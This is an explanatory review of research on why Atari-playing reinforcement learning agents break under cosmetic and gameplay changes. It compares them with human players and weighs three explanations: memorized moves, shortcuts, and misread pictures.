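A vision-language model, a network pretrained on large collections of images and text, can take a screenshot as input and answer in words. It has learned from many drawings of balls, ghosts and mazes before it plays a game, so it might depend less on exactly how those objects look in that game.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, trained an agent based on the model Qwen3.5-9B to play their own version of Pac-Man. They changed the game's mazes rather than its colors or sprites, so their results don't cover cosmetic changes.

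In the first stage, the model received the maze as text and chose one direction at a time. Before training, it cleared none of 96 games on eight mazes held back from training. After training on progressively harder mazes, it cleared 78. Two earlier versions of the trained model had cleared 77 and 61 of the 96 games at the previous level, but neither cleared any games on larger mazes with a different structure.

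In the second stage, the researchers trained the visual part of the model to write out the contents of screenshots, and counted an answer as correct only if every cell of the maze was right. Training on mazes of one size gave 256 correct answers out of 531, and training on several sizes gave 401. The version trained on several sizes also read 182 of 216 mazes correctly at sizes it had not trained on. Varied training helped here with reading a screen, not with playing from it.

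The model played from screenshots by choosing among routes that another program had prepared using the game's internal state. That program also checked the routes for danger and carried out the moves. On one fixed maze with three extra lives, improving the danger checks and making the agent commit to its chosen route raised the number of games cleared from 40 to 62 out of 64. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the gain came from the supporting program.

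## Do people cope with the same changes, and is the comparison fair?

Blüml and colleagues tested both people and agents on altered Atari games. They recruited players online and used 15 games, with one variant of each. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, each player spent 15 minutes on the original game and then 15 on the variant. People scored higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. Agents trained with IMPALA lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15 variants, and agents trained with the other algorithms lost more.

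The study reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Its appendix supports the lower figure, as the researchers kept data from 128 of the 160 people who finished. If each person played one game, that leaves eight or nine people per game, so a small gain or loss in any single game could be due to chance.

### People on a recolored Breakout

Most of the 15 variants change how the game plays, so the overall result is weak evidence about cosmetic changes. In Breakout, the clearest example of a visual change, people averaged 8.35 points on the original and 10.31 on the recolored version. Their lead over random play grew by about a third, whereas the PPO agents lost 99% of theirs when the paddle and ball turned red.

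Boxing is also among the 13 games where people improved, but it is very weak evidence. People scored below random play on both versions, so they had no measurable skill that the change could reduce.

Even in Breakout, the people were beginners, while the PPO agents had trained for the equivalent of 39 days of play and scored 391 on the original game. A player with half an hour of practice may depend less on exact details of the screen. Researchers could check this by taking an agent from early in training, when it also scores about 8 points, and testing it on the new colors.

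### Practice, instructions and the choice of variants

Everyone played the original first, so people had more experience when they reached the variant. Some of their improvement probably came from practice. Researchers could measure how much by having a control group play the original twice, or by having half the players start with the variant.

Blüml and colleagues treat an altered game as easier than the original, and call it a simplification, if people score at least as well on it. A slightly harder game could pass that test if practice made up for the added difficulty.

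Practice is a much poorer explanation for why people's performance didn't collapse. If the new colors had reduced their skill by as large a share as they reduced the PPO agents' skill, people would have needed to become more than a hundred times better within the session to hide the loss. For a loss like IMPALA's, which kept a quarter of its lead in Breakout, they would have needed to become about five times better. That is more plausible for beginners, but still a lot to expect in fifteen minutes.

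People may also have had help, since the study's sample information page names the modification and the agents had no equivalent. Written instructions seem to help considerably in ordinary Frostbite, a game about jumping between ice floes. In *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017), a group that read the original manual before playing averaged 1,848 points in their first game, against 356 for people who started without it. A manual explains far more than a note about a new color, so the benefit in the HackAtari study was probably smaller.

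Blüml and colleagues also chose variants on which most agents were already known to do badly, so the 10 large losses out of 15 don't estimate how often IMPALA would fail on a random variant. Painting Breakout's bricks red, for example, hurt few agents, and most would have looked about as steady as people on that variant. A more balanced set would also include changes likely to confuse a person, such as swapping the two players' colors in Tennis.

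### When people do depend on the picture

People can do much worse when a game looks strange, at least if they have never played it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, collects a key and reaches a door. They let players use the arrow keys but did not explain the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways, keeping the layout, the reward and the shortest route the same, and recruited 120 new players online for each version.

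| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks covering the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
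| All these cues hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. People had been using the picture to work out what to do, and without it they had to learn by trial and error.

Knowing what a key is for mattered less than two more general expectations. The first is that anything distinct from its surroundings is worth visiting, and the decoy blocks made this expectation useless. The second is that things that look alike behave alike. A player who learns that one texture marks a ladder can normally recognize the other ladders, but not when each ladder has a different texture.

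With every cue hidden, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average presumably covers only those who finished, so it probably understates the difficulty. Many players said they could get through this version only by memorizing it.

Dubey and colleagues then trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on the original and disguised versions of a smaller, simpler game. They rewarded the agent for exploring as well as for finishing, because A3C was still far from solving the game after 10 million steps. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be climbed did not significantly change how long the agent took to learn. Only the version without visual similarity slowed it, nearly doubling the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional network, whose design favors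 treating similar shapes alike. Each average covers five successful training runs, so the averages don't show whether the agent failed more often on some versions.

In Dubey and colleagues' study, people depended on the look of the game and the network mostly didn't, the reverse of the HackAtari result. But the two experiments tested different abilities. Dubey and colleagues measured how long it takes to figure out an unfamiliar game, and their agent could adjust its weights to each new set of visuals. In the HackAtari study, people already knew that the paddle moves sideways and that the ball must not get past it. They only had to work out which shape was now the paddle, which they could do by moving the joystick and watching what moved. The agents' weights were frozen, so they had to play with a network fitted to the old visuals.

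The closest match to a zero-shot test would be to have people learn the original version and then switch to a disguised one, but nobody in Dubey and colleagues' experiment did this. The results of such a test would need careful interpretation, because the layout never changes and a player could finish by repeating a remembered route.

Tsividis and colleagues found no such harm when they blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in Frostbite so that people couldn't tell what they were. New players averaged 417 points in their first game, compared with 356 on the normal screen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The intervals around both averages are wide enough that blurring could still have caused a moderate loss. But the result makes sense, because knowing about real birds hardly helps in a game where they push the player around. The water, ice floes and igloos remained recognizable,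 and the blurred animals still stood out as objects. Both studies therefore fit the idea that people rely more on general expectations about objects than on knowing what each one is.

### The case that the test is unfair

People who play Breakout have spent their lives seeing the same objects in different lighting, and they have seen balls and cars in many colors. When the ball is recolored, they can draw on what they learned long before the experiment. The agent has seen only one ball, always drawn the same way, so it had no evidence that the ball's color is irrelevant.

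Tsividis and colleagues raised a similar objection to some comparisons of how fast people and agents learn Atari games. They call these comparisons unfair because "humans come to these tasks with a working visual system", while the network has to build one during training. To partly correct for this, they compared how quickly people and agents were improving when they had the same score. This matches their level of play, but the agent still lacks a person's experience of how objects vary.

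The agent also gets a different image from the one a person sees. A new color that stands out to a person may nearly vanish in the agent's grayscale frames, as with the blue paddle in Pong.

The objection is stronger for changes that people couldn't cope with either. Suppose a program scrambles the positions of Breakout's pixels in the same way for every frame. The change counts as cosmetic, because reversing the scramble recovers the original screen exactly, but a person would see something like static and lose. We would conclude that their skill doesn't extend to pictures so unlike any they have seen, not that they had never understood Breakout.

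People cope with cosmetic changes that resemble variation they already know, but not with all cosmetic changes. Researchers tend to pick changes that look harmless to them. This weakens any claim that the agents lack an ability that people have without learning it.

People's expectations can also hurt their performance. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a visible princess and rewards hidden in space that looked empty. All 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

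### What a human-level score was supposed to show

A zero-shot test still measures what an agent has learned. Missing experience explains why the agent can't play with a red ball, but anyone who wants to use it on a slightly different screen needs to know that it can't. The experimenters also chose to train it on a single rendering, so the test is a fair check on their training method, even if it is an unfair comparison between the agent and a person.

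Defenders of the test also argue that people had taken human-level scores as a sign of human-like understanding. The best-known source of such scores is *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. The paper opens by saying that agents facing problems of real-world complexity must build efficient representations from what they sense and "use these to generalize past experience to new situations", and that humans and other animals seem to do this.

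The sentence describes what an agent has to do, but Mnih and colleagues didn't test whether DQN can do it on an altered game. They trained a separate network for each of 49 games and evaluated it on the same unmodified game. They counted a score as human-level if it was at least 75% of a professional tester's, after subtracting the random-play score from both. The tester had about two hours of practice per game, and the agent had about 38 days of game experience. By that definition, a network can be at human level in Breakout even if it can't cope with any other Breakout screen.

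"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" reports one narrow test of generalization. The researchers showed the Space Invaders network positions from 30 minutes of human play, then plotted its outputs so that similar ones were close together. The positions from human play formed a structure much like those from the agent's own games. This is some evidence that the network could handle positions reached by another player, but all of these positions had the game's ordinary graphics.

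Other statements in the paper could be read as claiming more for DQN. Mnih and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks build in robustness to natural changes such as viewpoint or scale. That is hard to reconcile with Korkmaz's later finding that a shift of a pixel or two could ruin an agent's play. Google Research presented DQN as the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" and imagined similar technology planning a backpacking trip through Europe. Only the learning method was general, since each trained network played a single game. Neither source claims that DQN understood the games as a person does. People often infer this from the scores, and results on the altered games refute that inference more directly than they refute anything Mnih and colleagues reported.

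A fairer comparison would give the agent experience more like a person's. Researchers could train a network on many other games while constantly changing the colors of the objects, then train it on Breakout in the usual colors only, and finally test it with a red paddle and ball. If it kept its score, agents' usual lack of varied experience would explain much of the gap between them and people. If it still failed, people would have to be relying on more than the varied experience they already had, perhaps working out during play which object is which.

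## Have the agents memorized what the screen looks like?

An agent could have memorized a game in more than one sense. It might have stored a sequence of moves that once worked. It might use the screen but rely on a cue that merely accompanies good play. Or its policy might be sound but fail only because the network's early layers turn the new picture into numbers that the later layers can't use. All three agents can earn the same score on the original game, but they should fail different tests.

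| Test | Memorized moves | Shortcut | Misread picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colors, same game | No loss if the agent ignores the screen | Loss if the cue looks different | Loss |
| Usual colors, unusual situation | Loss | Loss if the cue now misleads | Little loss |
| Random delays to the agent's moves | Loss | Little loss | Little loss |
| Old picture restored by translation | Recovery if the screen triggers the moves | Recovery | Recovery |

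Recoloring can't affect an agent that ignores the screen, so memorization can explain the failures after recoloring only if the agents have memorized which move to make on each familiar screen.

The distinction between a shortcut and a misread picture is less clear. A Breakout filter that responds to a single gray value is a shortcut in the broad sense, because the game doesn't depend on that value. It counts as misreading here if the rest of the network uses the filter's output to track the ball, because repairing the filter would then repair the agent. The shortcut explanation covers agents that better vision wouldn't help because they track the wrong thing, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

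### An agent that replays its best game

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the early ALE added none. Nearly every game began in the same state each time it was played, and the same moves always led to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this predictability.

The Brute keeps a tree of every history it has tried, where a history is the full record of actions and screens since the game began. Trying a branch once is enough to learn its score, because the result never changes. The Brute works backward from the ends of the branches to find the best one, then follows it, occasionally making a random move to look for something better. It does this without learning anything about balls or enemies.

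To expose such agents, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, the random repetition that later studies adopted. If the agent chooses action a at step t, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where ς is usually 0.25. The interference is slight. A new move takes effect a third of a frame late on average, and an agent that responds to the screen can correct for the delay. A fixed list of moves can't. If the list changes direction 20 times, all 20 changes happen on time in only about 3 games out of 1,000.

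The table shows average scores over the last 100 games of training, after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

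Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, its score fell by at least 62% in every game tested, while DQN's fell by at most 11%. In an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

An ordinary DQN agent trained in a predictable game might still memorize moves. Each algorithm here was trained from scratch with sticky actions, so the table shows only that DQN can learn without a predictable game. Machado and colleagues reproduce an example from another method, HyperNEAT, which evolves networks instead of training them step by step. Networks evolved without randomness did much worse when mild randomness was added. Those evolved with randomness scored lower in the predictable games but held up better.

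*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) provides more direct evidence on DQN. It compares test games that begin with up to 30 idle moves with games in which the agent takes over from one of 100 positions in a human expert's game, where memorized opening moves are useless. Across 57 games, DQN's median score was 79.1% of human performance with the idle moves and 68.5% from the expert's positions. Double DQN's medians were 117.8% and 110.9%. The scores from the two kinds of start aren't strictly comparable, since a late position leaves fewer points to win, but agents that only replayed moves could hardly have scored so similarly on both.

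Replaying a memorized list of moves explains the recoloring results even less well. The agents that Blüml and colleagues tested had trained with sticky actions, where the game repeats the previous action with a probability of, as usual, 0.25, so a fixed list of moves couldn't have earned their scores. Their performance still collapsed when the boxer or the Breakout ball turned red.

A memorized route is more plausible for Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent, because it trained in a game without randomness and improved most when its training games opened with random moves.

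### Weights that training never has to settle

The third explanation is incomplete without a reason why a sound policy would break when irrelevant pixels change. The simplified network below illustrates one possible reason, using invented numbers.

Suppose the network has one weight per pixel for each action, with no layers in between. The difference between the estimated values of two actions is then

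$$D = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where x_i is the brightness of pixel i, w_i is the difference between the two actions' weights on that pixel, and b is a constant. The agent prefers the first action whenever D is positive.

If a background pixel always has the same brightness, its term w_i x_i never changes and acts as part of the constant b. Training can correct the total of all these fixed terms, but it has no evidence about how to divide that total among the pixels. Two pixels of brightness 1 with weights of 0.3 and −0.3 contribute exactly as much as two pixels with weights of zero. On a black background, the weights have even more freedom. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel, so a weight on a pixel that is always 0 keeps the random value it started with. (An ℓ₂ penalty would slowly shrink it, one reason such penalties might help here.)

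Suppose D is 0.10 and someone draws a 12 × 12 pixel square on the background. The square covers 144 pixels, about 2% of an 84 × 84 frame. If each changed pixel shifts D by 0.001 against the better action, D falls by 0.144, from 0.10 to −0.044. The agent now picks the other action, although the ball and paddle look exactly as before.

The example depends on all 144 shifts having the same sign. If their signs were random, most would cancel, and the typical total would be 0.001 × √144, or 0.012, which is far too small to change the choice. Changing all 7,056 pixels would typically shift the total by 0.084, and would overturn a lead of 0.10 about one time in eight. Random leftover weights therefore explain damage from a whole new background more easily than damage from one small shape.

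Real Atari networks have less freedom than this, because training a convolutional filter where the ball passes also changes how it responds to the empty background. The illustration better fits the later layer that has separate weights for each position. Where a patch of screen never changes, that layer's inputs from the filters are constant, and training again determines only the combined effect of its weights on them.

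### How small are the gaps between actions?

Whether shifts of this size matter depends on how far apart the real values are. Researchers call the difference between the highest and second-highest estimates in a situation the action gap:

$$G(s) = Q(s, a_1) - Q(s, a_2)$$

where a₁ is the action with the highest value and a₂ the runner-up. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a measured figure for a Double DQN agent in Seaquest. The average gap was about 0.04, while the average value of a situation was about 15. An error of 0.3% in one estimate would be enough to reverse a typical choice. As Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, point out, minor changes to the estimates can therefore quickly change which action the agent prefers.

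The gaps are small partly because each choice matters little. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, point to the pace of the games, in which an agent chooses a new action 15 times a second. The estimated value of a poor action also assumes that the agent plays well from the next step on, so a single mistake lowers the estimate only slightly.

A new color stays on screen, however, so the same mistake can recur throughout the game. If the agent always took the second-best action, losing 0.04 each time, the total loss with the usual discount factor of 0.99 would be 0.04 / (1 − 0.99), or 4 out of a value of 15. This estimate is rough because it treats the network's estimates as exact and assumes that the average gap stays the same as the game goes worse. But it suggests a loss of about a quarter of the value, much less than the collapse in Breakout. For a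 collapse that large, the new picture would have to lead the agent to much worse actions, or change its choices when the gap is large.

Ordinary training also changes many of an agent's choices without ruining its score. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared an agent's preferred actions before and after a single update to its weights. Across 15 Atari games, about 9% of a Double DQN agent's choices changed. Late in training, when its Pong score was flat, about 5% still changed with every update. When the researchers asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it takes to change 10% of an agent's choices, the median guess was 1,000.

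Schaul and colleagues examined which choices changed in Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball. Once the agent had mastered the game, most changes came while the ball was still high and several moves were equally good, and changes in critical situations became rarer. A count of reversed choices after recoloring would therefore be of little use by itself. An experimenter should also record how much each reversal lowers the expected score.

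Some training methods are designed to widen the gap. Advantage learning, which *Increasing the Action Gap* adapts for DQN, lowers each action's training target by a fraction of the difference between its value and the best action's. It greatly reduced the number of reversals in experiments by Schaul and colleagues. Nagarajan and colleagues add a final layer that gives all actions a shared baseline, so the rest of the network can mainly learn the differences between them. This widened the gap relative to the average value in most of 57 games.

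These methods offer a simple test of the third explanation. If narrow gaps make agents brittle, agents with wider gaps should lose less when the ball turns red, as long as the disturbance from the new color doesn't grow with the gap. The same idea could apply to PPO, which has no Q-values but computes a score for each action before turning the scores into probabilities. The Seaquest figure doesn't show how close those scores are.

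### Scenery that moves with progress

A background that never changes gives an agent no information, but other parts of the picture can carry information that a good player shouldn't depend on. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) study agents that come to depend on such features.

Their main example is *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earns reward for how far right the character runs. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and other scenery. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that received only the scoreboard as input. It still reached the target reward of 5,000 on the training levels, presumably by using the display as a clock to time its memorized moves. In this case, the replay and shortcut explanations both apply.

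They also trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out and tested them on new levels. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the standard Atari network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the IMPALA network. Separate runs differed by about 40, so the gain, though small, is probably real. Hiding the scoreboard removed one unhelpful cue, but the clouds were still visible.

The formal version splits the screen into two parts. Let e(s) be the features that matter, such as the character and the enemies, and let d_θ(s) be the decoration, where θ selects one of many possible looks. A function h combines them into the screen:

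$$o_\theta(s) = h(e(s), d_\theta(s))$$

The game's rules are the same for every look θ. Song and colleagues define the generalization gap as the average score on the looks used in training minus the average score over all possible looks. A policy that ignores the decoration has a gap of zero. Standard Atari training uses a single look, so it doesn't reward the agent for ignoring the decoration.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the right action is a number x, such as how far to move the paddle, and that x can be read from both the ball and the scenery. The agent computes

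$$a = \alpha x + (1 - \alpha) x$$

with the first term taken from the ball and the second from the scenery. Every value of α gives the right action, so the training score can't favor one over another. If a new look reverses the scenery, so that it now indicates −x, the action becomes (2α − 1)x. An agent with α = 1 plays on as before. With α = 0.5, the two terms cancel and the paddle stays where it is. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same comparison with ordinary supervised learning, where many rules may fit the data and few capture the mechanism behind it.

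Song and colleagues prove that in a simple linear control problem, gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, can't remove the part of the policy that depends on the decoration. In larger experiments with linear policies, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs. Random shifts in the 144-pixel illustration add up at the same rate.

They distinguish their problem from Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout tests, where the background has little or no connection with progress, and this difference affects which explanations can apply. Sonic's timer is a shortcut because it predicts the right move, but Breakout's black background predicts nothing, so failures there can come only from weights that training left unsettled or from a new shape that resembles an object.

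Song and colleagues also measured how much decoration a network can memorize. They hid the useful half of the picture and trained networks on the decoration alone, again in a simple control problem. The standard Atari network could learn 30 looks at once but not 50. The IMPALA network could learn 2 but not 5, and a larger version of it couldn't learn even 2. More capacity didn't lead to more memorization, so the design of the network must matter too. This might be one reason IMPALA agents kept more of their score in the recolored Breakout, although the PPO agents that may have shared their network design did not.

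### Which explanation fits which game?

For Pong, the shortcut explanation is the strongest. Most agents lost when the opponent's paddle stopped following the ball, even though every object kept its usual colors. An agent that had a sound policy but trouble recognizing unfamiliar images should have coped, because the screen looked almost the same. A memorized list of moves wouldn't have worked with the sticky actions used in training.

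Breakout is harder to judge. Foley and colleagues' agents returned balls launched at angles that never occur at the start of a normal game, so they had learned more than a list of moves. Image translation showed that Gamrian and Goldberg's agent still had a usable policy. That doesn't establish that only its vision had failed, because translation also restores every cue that might trigger a stored response. An agent that had memorized what to do on each familiar screen would have recovered just as well.

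The bricks disappear as the game advances, so they track progress much as the timer does in Sonic. They accounted for a large share of the saliency in Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents, which failed when the bricks changed color. That failure looks more like dependence on a feature that changes with progress than an inability to find the ball.

Misreading the screen is an unlikely explanation for the Amidar agent's failures on boards drawn in the usual way. It is even less likely in Freeway, where agents given the cars' exact positions never scored once the cars stopped moving. These agents didn't have to work out the positions from the screen, so the fault was in their policy.

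The explanations can be true of the same agent. A Pong agent might follow the opponent's paddle as a shortcut and also fail to detect that paddle in a new color. Fixing the detection problem would then restore its score in the ordinary game but leave the shortcut in place.

### A test that could separate them

Pong would suit a decisive experiment, because the ball and the opponent's paddle can be cues for different moves. Starting with an agent trained with sticky actions, the experimenter would place the ball and the opponent's paddle at unrelated heights, using many combinations that never occur in normal play, and record where the agent moves its own paddle. The experimenter would then repeat the same situations in new colors that remain clearly visible after the conversion to gray.

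The last step would repair the agent's vision without teaching it to play. HackAtari's color replacement would supply pairs of screens showing the same moment in the old and new colors. The experimenter would use only pairs from ordinary games and retrain the early layers until each recolored screen produced the same features as its original. The experimenter would keep the later layers frozen and would not use the score in training.

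| Agent | Unrelated heights, usual colors | Unrelated heights, new colors | New colors after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses to familiar screens | Follows neither reliably | Follows neither reliably | Follows neither reliably |
| Shortcut | Follows the opponent | Follows the opponent only if it can still detect that paddle | Follows the opponent |
| Sound policy, misread picture | Follows the ball | Fails to follow the ball | Follows the ball |

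The repair should first restore the score in the ordinary recolored game. If it doesn't, the early layers still produce the wrong features, and the results in the last column can't distinguish between the explanations. If it does, the agent's moves at unrelated heights would show what the restored policy had been using all along.
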